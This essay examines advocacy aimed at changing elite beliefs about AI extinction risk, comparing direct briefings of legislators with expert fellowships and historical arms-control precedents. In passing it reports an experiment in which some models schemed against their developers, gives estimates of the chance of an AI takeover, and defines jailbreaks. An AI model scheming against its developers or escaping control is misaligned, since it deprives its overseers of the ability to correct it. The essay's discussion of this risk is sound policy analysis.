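# Changing what decision-makers believe about AI risk, and how to tell whether it works

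## What it means to make elite beliefs about AI risk a goal

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability at most mental work. Some AI researchers, and many people outside the field, fear that this could end in catastrophe. Their central worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. They expect the danger to be greatest with superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other researchers think the danger is remote or the argument for it is weak. A fairly small number of people in governments and companies determine whether anyone takes precautions, and what they do depends partly on which of these views they hold.

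Most political work on AI risk aims at a specific policy, such as licensing large models or requiring companies to report accidents. Making elite beliefs a goal means trying to get ministers, officials, researchers and executives to understand the danger and treat carelessness about it as unacceptable, whatever bill is under discussion. This goes further than the field's long-standing habit of talking to powerful people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that the discussion of AI safety ran for years behind closed doors, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach.

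### Who counts as an elite

Elites here are the people who set, enforce or publicly interpret AI policy, and those who run or staff the companies building advanced AI. They include the minister who sponsors a bill, the regulator who decides whether to fine anyone under it, and the columnist who explains it to the public.

Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, estimates that about 100 people worldwide set direction, with another 1,000 or so staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank analysts and leading journalists around them. Segerie, who runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on catastrophic risk, includes the larger group because he argues that a president holds roughly the average of his advisers' views, and the advisers take theirs from the media and the people around them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay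 for the research group AI Impacts, guesses that convincing just the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown, though she admits that she has little evidence for this. Both counts rest on a test that Maas (2023) states in general form in *Advanced AI governance*. A key actor is someone whose decisions shape the outcome of advanced AI, either directly or, as with a columnist, by strongly affecting what other actors decide.

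The definition excludes voters, though they elect some of the people it covers. Americans broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank it low against other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) says that elites and institutions shape policy on low-ranked issues more than any popular mandate does. That is a reason to try to persuade elites, but the paper uses it to argue for mobilising the public, because elites left to themselves will probably side with the technology industry.

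### Believing, ranking, saying, expecting, acting

If someone reports that a senator on a technology committee is "worried about AI", that could mean any of five things.

Saying that a senator believes in AI risk could mean that she holds some claim about the risk to be true, with more or less confidence. But the risk involves several claims. Segerie would like policymakers to accept that superintelligence is a real possibility, that it may be only years away, that the companies do not know how to control it, that AI which improves AI would speed everything up, and that nobody else has the problem under control. The senator might accept that superintelligence is possible but not expect it until 2060. That belief would not change what she does in her present term, since hardly anyone gives priority to a problem they expect to arrive after they have left office.

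The report could also be about salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person is paying attention to, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. A decision-maker may tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI but not think about it between polls. Segerie sees this gap in the general public. Concern is rising when people are asked about AI directly, but AI barely appears among the priorities they name unprompted, though it is becoming more common there too.

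A decision-maker can express less concern about AI risk in public than she feels, or more. Segerie reports that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely to him about human extinction are vague about it in their publications. His own organisation removed the page on risks from its website, which he now thinks was a mistake. A politician can also denounce rogue machines because doing so is popular at home.

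The fourth thing, what she expects her colleagues to think, is easy to overlook. Common knowledge is the state in which everyone in a group knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A small game in Grace's essay illustrates why it matters. Two developers each choose whether to build a powerful AI, and building costs one unit. If either builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each of them ten units. If the world survives, a lone builder takes ten units from the one who held back. Expected payoffs, with A's first, come out like this:

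| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A holds back** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

If A thinks B will build, A does better by building (a loss of six against a loss of ten). If A thinks B will hold back, A does better by holding back. Both developers believe in the danger, and to exactly the same degree, in the good outcome and in the bad one. The difference lies in what each expects of the other. So a campaigner could persuade both in separate private meetings and change nothing, where a declaration that each saw the other sign might have worked, if each also took the other's signature to be sincere. (With the same payoffs the pattern holds for any chance of disaster between 45 and 90 per cent; below that range each builds regardless, and above it neither does. Grace made the payoffs up, so the thresholds have no bearing on real laboratories.)

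Norms also develop from expectations of this kind. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, backed by approval or disapproval. People can follow a norm without believing in it. Grace points out that many people find Victorian clothes more handsome than modern ones but still do not wear them to work. A norm can also survive with few sincere adherents if those who fail to uphold it are publicly shamed. Maas lists a corresponding activity, norm entrepreneurship, in which someone states a complaint publicly so that others discover they share it.

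Finally, the senator may act, by voting for a bill or risking her standing to support it. Grace thinks many people are already convinced intellectually but have not changed their behaviour. Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels: aware that serious people see a big problem, convinced, actively pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when doing so hurts them or they are alone. In July 2026 he counted 40 sitting members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability). He put about three at the highest level. These are his own tallies, and he warns readers to discount them because he does this work for a living.

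### Why aim at beliefs when one could ask for a law

A law needs a majority to vote for a specific text, but once passed it binds even people who disagree with it, and anyone can look up whether it passed. A change in belief doesn't bind people who disagree and can't simply be looked up, but it can influence a wider range of decisions. Grace writes that if people broadly condemned the drift toward dangerous AI, the condemnation would "trickle into myriad decisions", including which jobs people take, what policies laboratories adopt and what laws legislatures pass.

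Dafoe (2020) sets out the same idea as a two-stage model in *AI governance*, which he wrote while leading the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state will later make highly consequential decisions about AI. Work done now can build assets that help them decide well, including technical solutions and a "shared perception of risks".

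One reason not to write the rules now is that nobody yet knows which rules the world will need. Dafoe predicts that any plan for controlling AI internationally is almost sure to fail if it is drafted many years ahead, because too much depends on unforeseeable details. He compares AI to the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined such a weapon in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of global control. Yet the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 was shaped by espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the quirks of a few men. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost killed the plan, and Bernard Baruch, who presented a version of it to the United Nations, distorted it. Because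 Groves controlled the information, he had also been able to spread the false belief in Washington that the American monopoly would last a long time, and this belief, held by a few people, shaped the whole negotiation. Dafoe recommends training experts and winning them trusted access to the decision-makers, but he does not call for a campaign of persuasion.

Segerie starts from nearly the opposite premise, that the useful rules are already known and companies and governments do not apply them. Both men end up caring about what decision-makers understand, Segerie because known rules go unused and the other because he expects the rules to come later. They would disagree about urgency and about how much a well-drafted bill could achieve today.

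The other reason to work on beliefs is that officials have to defend and enforce a rule after it passes. An official who accepted a testing requirement as part of a bargain, without understanding its purpose, has little reason to defend it when a company complains about the expense. Segerie expects this problem with the European Union's AI Act. He thinks that without more concern about the risks, the Act could bring no meaningful penalties even when companies clearly fail to comply, and he cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on social media platforms, as a case with barely any strong enforcement. That example is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because a regulator may also be lenient when it lacks staff or fears a trade dispute.

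Grace offers an objection to both reasons. Slowing a broad area of activity doesn't require anyone involved to understand the technology, and ignorant regulation does it every day, usually by accident. Opponents of genetically modified food impeded it without understanding the genetics. The case for changing beliefs is therefore strongest where a decision requires fine distinctions, such as telling a dangerous system from a harmless one, and weaker where a general slowdown would be enough.

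### From a meeting to an outcome

Trying to reduce AI risk by changing elite beliefs relies on a causal chain of five steps, any of which can fail. Someone explains the risk to an official, the official comes to believe it, she says so publicly, she or others who hear her make different decisions, and those decisions make the world safer.

People trying to change a decision-maker's beliefs about AI risk may never get a meeting. Segerie cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 97 meetings that senior European Commission figures held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A meeting may also leave the decision-maker's beliefs unchanged. Segerie expects almost nothing from half an hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities. Even people who believe in a risk may not name it publicly. Around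 ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed an appeal for "red lines" on AI, prepared a joint text for an international consultation that named no specific risk, because the drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter.

Public statements often produce no decision. Advocates have long wanted orders for synthetic DNA to be screened, so that nobody can buy by mail what they need to make a dangerous pathogen. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening, but it was still not mandatory when Segerie wrote. A decision can also go as the campaigner hoped without improving the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, says in a passage Grace quotes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

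If each of the five links held half the time, independently of the others, they would produce the outcome once in 32 attempts. Real cases can skip steps or take them in a different order. An official can act without ever speaking publicly, and a company can sign a pledge before its staff believe in it. But the low odds are still a good reason not to count meetings or speeches as results.

### Early statements of the aim

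The idea grew out of a broad definition of governance. In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) described the problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" for advanced AI. He listed the right worldview, along with incentives, training and time, among the things that people who build and use such systems should have. In the slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) defined governance as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, and put norms first among its components, ahead of laws. By that definition, changing what AI researchers expect of one another is governance, even if no legislature is involved.

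Maas was more exact about the place of beliefs. In his 2023 literature review, he treats them both as a condition that affects AI governance and as something to change. He lists stakeholder perceptions among the conditions that determine how hard AI will be to govern. These include what the public, policymakers and experts think about AI, and how their views might shift after a "warning shot" or under a campaign of motivated misinformation. In that part of the review, perceptions are something for researchers to survey and forecast. Much later, among the ways to influence AI developers, he lists campaigns to educate researchers about risk and to create common knowledge of what their colleagues think.

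In a forum reply to Grace's essay, one commenter complained that participants in the debate were treating the attitudes of the public, elites and policymakers as fixed, when they could also try to change them. The commenter thought many of these people might be quite open to persuasion if someone explained the arguments better. The AI safety community had already done a significant amount of this work, the commenter granted, but less than it could have, partly because it had often held back on purpose and partly because it had not made the work a priority. The commenter also saw several serious ways such an effort could backfire, was unsure that anyone should do more of it, and asked people to consult others in the field before taking any major step.

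In January 2015, AI researchers met in Puerto Rico and released an open letter on making AI beneficial. A second conference, at Asilomar in California, produced a list of principles in January 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Grace published her essay three weeks later. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That May, a one-sentence statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in November governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Alarm about AI spread through the US Congress in September 2026, with midterm elections due on 3 November and a lame-duck session to run into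 December.

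## The case for telling decision-makers plainly about extinction risk

Some campaigners think governments have done little about the risk of extinction from AI mainly because hardly anyone has explained it to the people in charge. They want to meet those people, describe the danger plainly and ask them to act. Nearly everyone who makes this argument works in advocacy, and much of their evidence comes from their own accounts of their meetings.

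### Precautions that nobody takes

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that companies and governments already know many useful precautions and don't take them. He cites ratings by SaferAI, which scores AI companies on how they manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59 per cent. So companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, though the other 41 points would take practices that none of them has yet. Segerie also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. Shlegeris now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with most of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother to take.

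Segerie estimates what political will could achieve using figures from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7 per cent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He has since raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, which lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84 per cent to 58 per cent. These are one person's judgements, and Segerie relies on them only for the direction of the effect.

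Segerie blames the inaction on ignorance. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Nobody has surveyed them, and he grants that some have had the conversation and dismissed it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, said after the New Delhi summit that talk of powerful AI seems impolite in global policy circles because people hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. If that perception is the main obstacle, hearing more from the same people won't help much. Segerie proposes sending advocates who are independent of the American companies.

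Segerie and his colleagues searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue and found the word "takeover" in one. A commenter then had an AI model read them all, and it found that 108, about 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie rechecked the 64 that his tool had flagged and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. More groups raise loss of control than his word search suggested, but few of them discuss the worst outcomes.

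### Four levels and five beliefs

Segerie's four levels of awareness run from Level 0, where a policymaker knows only that serious people see a big problem, to Level 3, where she keeps pushing for safety even when doing so harms her own interests. His meetings with senior policymakers typically start below Level 0. He places the 40 members of Congress who have spoken publicly at Level 0 (aware of the danger) or Level 1 (convinced of it). He names Senators Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal as Level 3 champions. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make companies test advanced systems before deployment.

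He says that the number of members speaking publicly has grown from a handful in early 2023 and doubles about every five and a half months. These claims can't both be true of the whole period, because growing from five members to 40 in three and a half years means doubling three times, at an average of more than a year per doubling.

One reader proposed eight levels instead of four, and Segerie accepted the change. The eight levels separate politicians who agree privately from those who have said so on the record, and reserve the top level for those who win over other politicians. The first distinction matters a lot to campaigners because a politician who agrees only in private does nothing to encourage her colleagues.

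He wants to convey five beliefs, most of which counter a reason officials have for not acting. Some officials are busy with bias and deepfakes, and others think superintelligence is science fiction. Many assume either that some more competent body is handling the problem or that the companies building superintelligence must know how to make it safe, though those companies have publicly called the problem unsolved. He would also tell officials that AI that improves AI makes other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks, arrive sooner, and that the possible outcomes include mass death.

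### Why they insist on naming extinction

ControlAI, a campaign group that began its current work in Britain, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* explains why this goal leads the group to talk only about extinction. A ban would require countries to slow general-purpose AI, give up economic and military advantages, and perhaps pay or pressure others to join. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who wrote the paper, expect an official who vaguely dislikes AI to settle for a half-measure once those sacrifices become clear, and only someone who believes that human survival depends on a ban to hold out for one. The reasoning is much weaker for goals that demand less. For example, an official who worries only about hacking might still support mandatory testing.

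The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation long known for technical research on AI alignment, has come to a similar position. Segerie notes that MIRI shifted its entire strategy to communications. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and MIRI's Malo Bourgon has testified to legislators.

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people, including those who work in policy, to state their real beliefs "loudly and often". It argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so if a speaker seems ashamed of the claim that AI could kill everyone, the listener will treat it as shameful. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that substitute arguments fail because they don't quite make sense. Someone who is worried about extinction but argues from deepfakes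 will sound confused or less than honest, and the official won't see a promising ally. Soares has talked with a variety of elected officials since mid-2023 and says they responded far better to directness.

Segerie is less strict. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to hold back in a first meeting, for instance when an official might adopt a useful recommendation without needing to understand catastrophic risk.

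### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI's proposals include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, limits on AI that can hack or automate AI research, and licences for advanced development. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a stance. Anyone can carry out the plan without asking ControlAI.

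lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* divides the second step, when the decision-makers are legislators, into five stages: outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. The essay declares a conflict of interest, because its writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in the British Parliament and about three people on the work. They emailed parliamentarians without an introduction and kept emailing those who didn't reply.

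A parliamentarian who accepts a briefing from ControlAI usually meets two people for about 45 minutes, and at the end they ask her to sign a short statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. A signatory therefore endorses other people's warning about extinction without quite making it herself, and she commits to regulation, which falls well short of the ban ControlAI wants. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed.

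ControlAI then looks for statements in the lawmaker's own words. It counts a statement only if its staff have briefed the lawmaker and the statement explicitly mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. Parliamentary action comes last and takes more creativity. Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, points out that one representative can do very little alone, so the staff have to find a suitable action for each.

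The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI contributed to the drafting of the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote in May.

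Miotti and colleagues chose stages they could count. A new graduate without unusual political talent can take charge of one number and work on raising it.

### What British parliamentarians knew, asked and doubted

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives the most detailed account of the briefings. Its author, García Martínez, is a policy adviser at ControlAI who held the meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the people she briefed were MPs, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

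Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to study the subject. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Parliamentarians liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions", and several said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI.

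If an adviser from a young organisation opened by saying that AI could cause extinction, people naturally asked "How so?", and she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she began with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and handed over the list of signatories. People read the names, and some remarked that even Bill Gates was there. She could then explain what worried the signatories. She also quoted the British technology secretary, who had said at Munich in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Polls helped with some parliamentarians, and they often asked to keep the press cuttings she showed them.

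Her explanations had to be simple enough for a politician to repeat. One was that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers don't write its abilities line by line and can't simply look at the finished system to see how it works. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that they are safe. She illustrated loss of control with an experiment in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, found that some models would scheme against their developers to pursue a goal they had been given.

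Some parliamentarians asked whether company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replied that scientists with no such interest say the same, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Others thought a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. One said a company's board would stop any unacceptable project because that is its job. She found it more useful to ask questions that brought out such assumptions than to contradict them.

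Others accepted the danger but saw no hope of controlling it. They asked how governments could manage something this powerful when they couldn't get videos of suicides off the internet. She answered that this was a reason to act before anyone built the technology. Parliamentarians also needed to be able to defend their support in their own words, and she expected those who couldn't to avoid speaking about it.

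Parliamentarians are polite, so García Martínez disregards compliments and looks at what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague. About one in three of those she briefed agreed to support the campaign. That is better evidence than a friendly meeting, though those who accepted an invitation were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored it. They also seem to have been persuaded in large part by who the signatories were, and a politician who defers to one list of experts may change her mind when a lobbyist shows her a different list.

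The 2023 statement is also getting old. Miotti and colleagues find that a single signature from years ago strikes politicians as a weak, almost fake response to the possible death of everyone. They want worried experts to speak publicly and often, and cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an example of the opposite. Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but when a senator asked whether he had jobs in mind, he talked about employment.

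### Waiting for colleagues to speak

A politician can be convinced by a briefing and still say nothing in public because she doesn't know how her colleagues would react. García Martínez once noticed a parliamentarian grow uneasy as she took notes, perhaps because he had said something he didn't want shared. ControlAI therefore aims for common knowledge, "so people know that other people know about this risk," as its chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), puts it in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*.

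Suppose ten MPs all privately accept that AI could cause extinction, but each will say so publicly only after enough others have. The first will speak without waiting for anyone, the second waits for one colleague, the third for two, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the first MP is slightly more cautious and also waits for one colleague, all ten stay silent, though none has changed his mind about AI. In a group like this, a campaigner who persuades one MP to speak could get all ten to do so.

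Nobody knows how real legislators are distributed, but Miotti and colleagues expect each public supporter to make the next one easier to win. This may also work across borders, since staff in other countries can start by pointing to the British signatories. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects quotations from officials who have already spoken. But some people would sign because their colleagues did, so a long list of names can reflect little conviction.

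Canada is ControlAI's main evidence that its method works outside Britain. According to Miotti and colleagues, one employee, Samuel Buteau, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and this led to several parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI. The witnesses included Buteau, Miotti and Connor Leahy of ControlAI; Bourgon of MIRI; Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI; and David Krueger of the group Evitable.

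A hearing suits the strategy well because members hear the argument together and it goes on the record. But these witnesses were already worried about extinction, and three of the eight worked for ControlAI, so we can't infer from the witness list what Canadian legislators thought of the argument. The claim that the briefings caused the hearings comes from ControlAI itself.

### How many times officials need to hear it

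The advocates disagree about how hard persuasion is. Alfour, who devised the plan, divides the work into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action. He says ControlAI in effect skips persuading, which he has found the easiest step because people already care about staying alive. Segerie thinks single conversations "cannot be the plan" and points to experiments in which even long doorstep conversations shifted attitudes only slightly.

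One good meeting might be enough to get an MP's signature but not to make AI one of the five things a minister works on each week. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes and data centres.

Segerie wants officials to hear the message repeatedly from people who don't depend on each other. An official who hears it five times from one campaigner can put it down to that campaigner's views, which is harder to do when it comes from five unconnected people. He admits that he often ignores a problem himself until a second source raises it. He says that researchers value novelty, and that funders who think like researchers turn down a group because another already does the same work. When colleagues told him that an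 institution was "already covered", he sometimes found that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

He also wants advocates to agree on a common demand, as the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons did. This could undermine the first recommendation, because officials who learn that the groups coordinated their message have less reason to treat them as independent.

### Researchers and advocates

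Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy in Washington, counted the people working full-time on AI governance in the United States in 2025. He found 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate, a figure Segerie uses in his argument. Green-Lowe sorted people by their job titles and public biographies and didn't publish the list. He left out his own staff of ten, who he expected would soon have to leave the field. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

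He argues that governance research does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. When there are many, a full-time researcher's work can help all of them, but a small group can't spare anyone for research. He also allows for researchers who do some advocacy. If all of them spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of a professional, there would still be the equivalent of about 180 full-time researchers to 65 full-time advocates.

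The comparison to a surveyor's work fits papers on the merits of various types of policy better than it fits technical research, which gives advocates much of the evidence they present. García Martínez relies on Apollo's experiment in her briefings, and Segerie shows every policymaker a study of AI models that misbehaved in tests. Green-Lowe left this kind of technical work out of his count.

Companies have far more access to ministers than other groups do. lgonza counts 8.7 industry voices for each voice from outside industry in meetings on AI at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. In an essay that asks for money, Miotti and colleagues guess that they have about a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban with 50 million dollars a year, and about a 30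 per cent chance with 500 million.

Green-Lowe's centre was one of the few groups in Washington that spoke openly about catastrophic risk and asked for strong legislation. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and it closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Segerie thought its strategy was sound and doesn't know why funders turned it down, though he suspects they find research organisations easier to support. The centre had also hired too fast, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two of its founding team, so funders may have been rejecting this organisation rather than advocacy in general.

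## The case for gaining influence through expertise and trust

Other people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI think it is a mistake to open with extinction. Officials spend their days on problems they already have, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or a technical standard their ministry must comment on by Friday, and they call back people who help with these. If one of those people tells them two years later that humans could lose control of AI systems, they have a reason to take the warning seriously. A stranger who raises this in a first meeting may not get a second one. On this view, people gain lasting influence by advising officials, joining their staff and writing the reports they consult.

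Officials need expert help. Segerie writes that some people in charge of AI in a government don't know what a jailbreak is (a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety rules). He argues for speaking openly about catastrophe, but his own meetings also show the value of a trusted adviser. After Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, ministers' advisers asked him whether it was just hype. He told them that Anthropic is very good at marketing and the raw abilities were somewhat inflated, but the underlying trend was real. They were suspicious of Anthropic and were unlikely to accept this from the company itself.

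### When governments turn to experts

Political scientists have a theory of this kind of influence. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal International Organization defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things. They hold common values, which give them a reason to act. They agree on what causes the problems they work on, and therefore on which policies would help. They use the same standards to judge whether a claim is true. And they apply their skills to a common set of problems, presumably because they think this will make people better off.

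A community of experts gains influence when officials are uncertain, either because their success depends on what other states do or because nobody can fully estimate the consequences of acting. Officials then want someone to explain how a process works and what would follow from each option. These explanations also shape what officials believe their country's interests are. If members of the community later win posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

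Policymakers often don't notice how little they understand until a shock forces them to. According to Haas, organisation theorists expect them to then defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, while political theorists expect them to defer only to advice that serves goals they already had. The difference matters to an AI expert who has spent years earning a minister's trust, because if the political theorists are right, the minister will ignore him when his advice no longer serves the minister's goals.

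AI policy clearly has the uncertainty that Haas describes, but it is less clear that it has an epistemic community. The researchers who fear loss of control share values and an account of how it could happen, but the wider profession does not agree with them, and officials can find eminent scientists on either side. Haas notes that where evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments have tended to settle the issue on political grounds. He also reports that earlier studies of American science policy found that scientists had, at best, a slight and temporary influence.

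### The experts behind the 1972 treaty

The most encouraging precedent comes from Emanuel Adler's article in the same issue of the journal, on American arms-control experts and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles are meant to intercept incoming nuclear missiles. They can be dangerous even though they only defend. If one superpower could shield its cities, the other might doubt its ability to retaliate, and respond by building more missiles or striking early in a crisis. The experts concluded that both countries would be safer if each stayed vulnerable to the other.

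These experts were physicists, engineers, economists and strategists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They included the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Around 1960 they developed a theory of arms control as limited cooperation between enemies, a more modest aim than disarmament. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers. Adler argues that leaders therefore based their expectations about such a war on theories and abstract models, which these experts supplied.

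Their ideas entered government largely because they joined it themselves. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year. Soviet scientists heard the argument at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two ABM sites.

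Adler stresses that the community was national. Americans developed the theory at home, their government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the other side. Haas concludes from this and several other cases in the issue that experts who frame a question early can bring about the outcome they prefer and rule out others.

The study can't show how much of the treaty was due to the experts. ABM systems were expensive and might not have worked, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear losing a race against better American technology. Americans also protested against the planned sites in the late 1960s, and protest alone can put arms control on a government's agenda. Anyone who traces one set of ideas from academic seminars to a treaty will find those ideas at each stage. To know whether they were necessary, we would need similar cases in which governments lacked such advice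 or ignored it.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises most research on the theory for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. Some expert networks have also had less success. In the 1990s, a similar network of scientists and strategists supported US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security, but many of the programmes later faltered, according to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of that network. People usually blame high-level politics and changing national interests for this. In a case from Haas's own collection, economists planning the post-war order reached agreement, but it mattered only in areas away from the main political fights.

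The precedent still appeals to people in AI safety. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Adler's article, *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends the article as the story of a community much like the forum's own. But twelve years passed between the theory and the treaty, and many who hope to repeat the success think dangerous AI could arrive in much less time.

### Technical staff inside government

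Fellowships are the most direct way to put experts inside government, as Wiesner was, though in less senior positions. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* describes the aim as bridging the gap between technical experts and the US government. A member of Congress with a fellow on staff can ask the fellow whether a company's claim is true instead of relying on the company's lobbyist. The fellow learns how the office works, and may stay in government and move into more senior roles.

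Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows full-time since 2022 and is placing another 35 in 2026, with a placement rate of 100 per cent, according to a job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate* at the institute. Past hosts include the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Horizon says in a Binghamton University listing, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), that over 90 per cent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government work. Segerie founded ML4Good, which has run more than 20 short training courses in ten countries in Europe and elsewhere. He says about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work at places such as the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and MATS, a research training programme.

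These figures come from the organisations themselves, and they count jobs. Horizon exists to place every fellow in an office, so a perfect placement rate mostly shows that offices want free or cheap expertise. The alumni figure is more interesting, but applicants already want a career in policy. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how many fellows would have got policy jobs anyway, but not whether having a fellow changes an office's decisions.

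Haas cites research on professionals in government agencies which found that their training and personal views affect how far they support the agency's mission. So a safety researcher who joins the Commerce Department need not turn into a typical Commerce official. But Haas also warns that a shared faith in science doesn't protect experts from the pressures of the institutions they work in. For example, a fellow's boss may ask her for a speech about beating China. Fellowships also have a political downside, because journalists have criticised the funding behind some fellows.

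### A report that governments share

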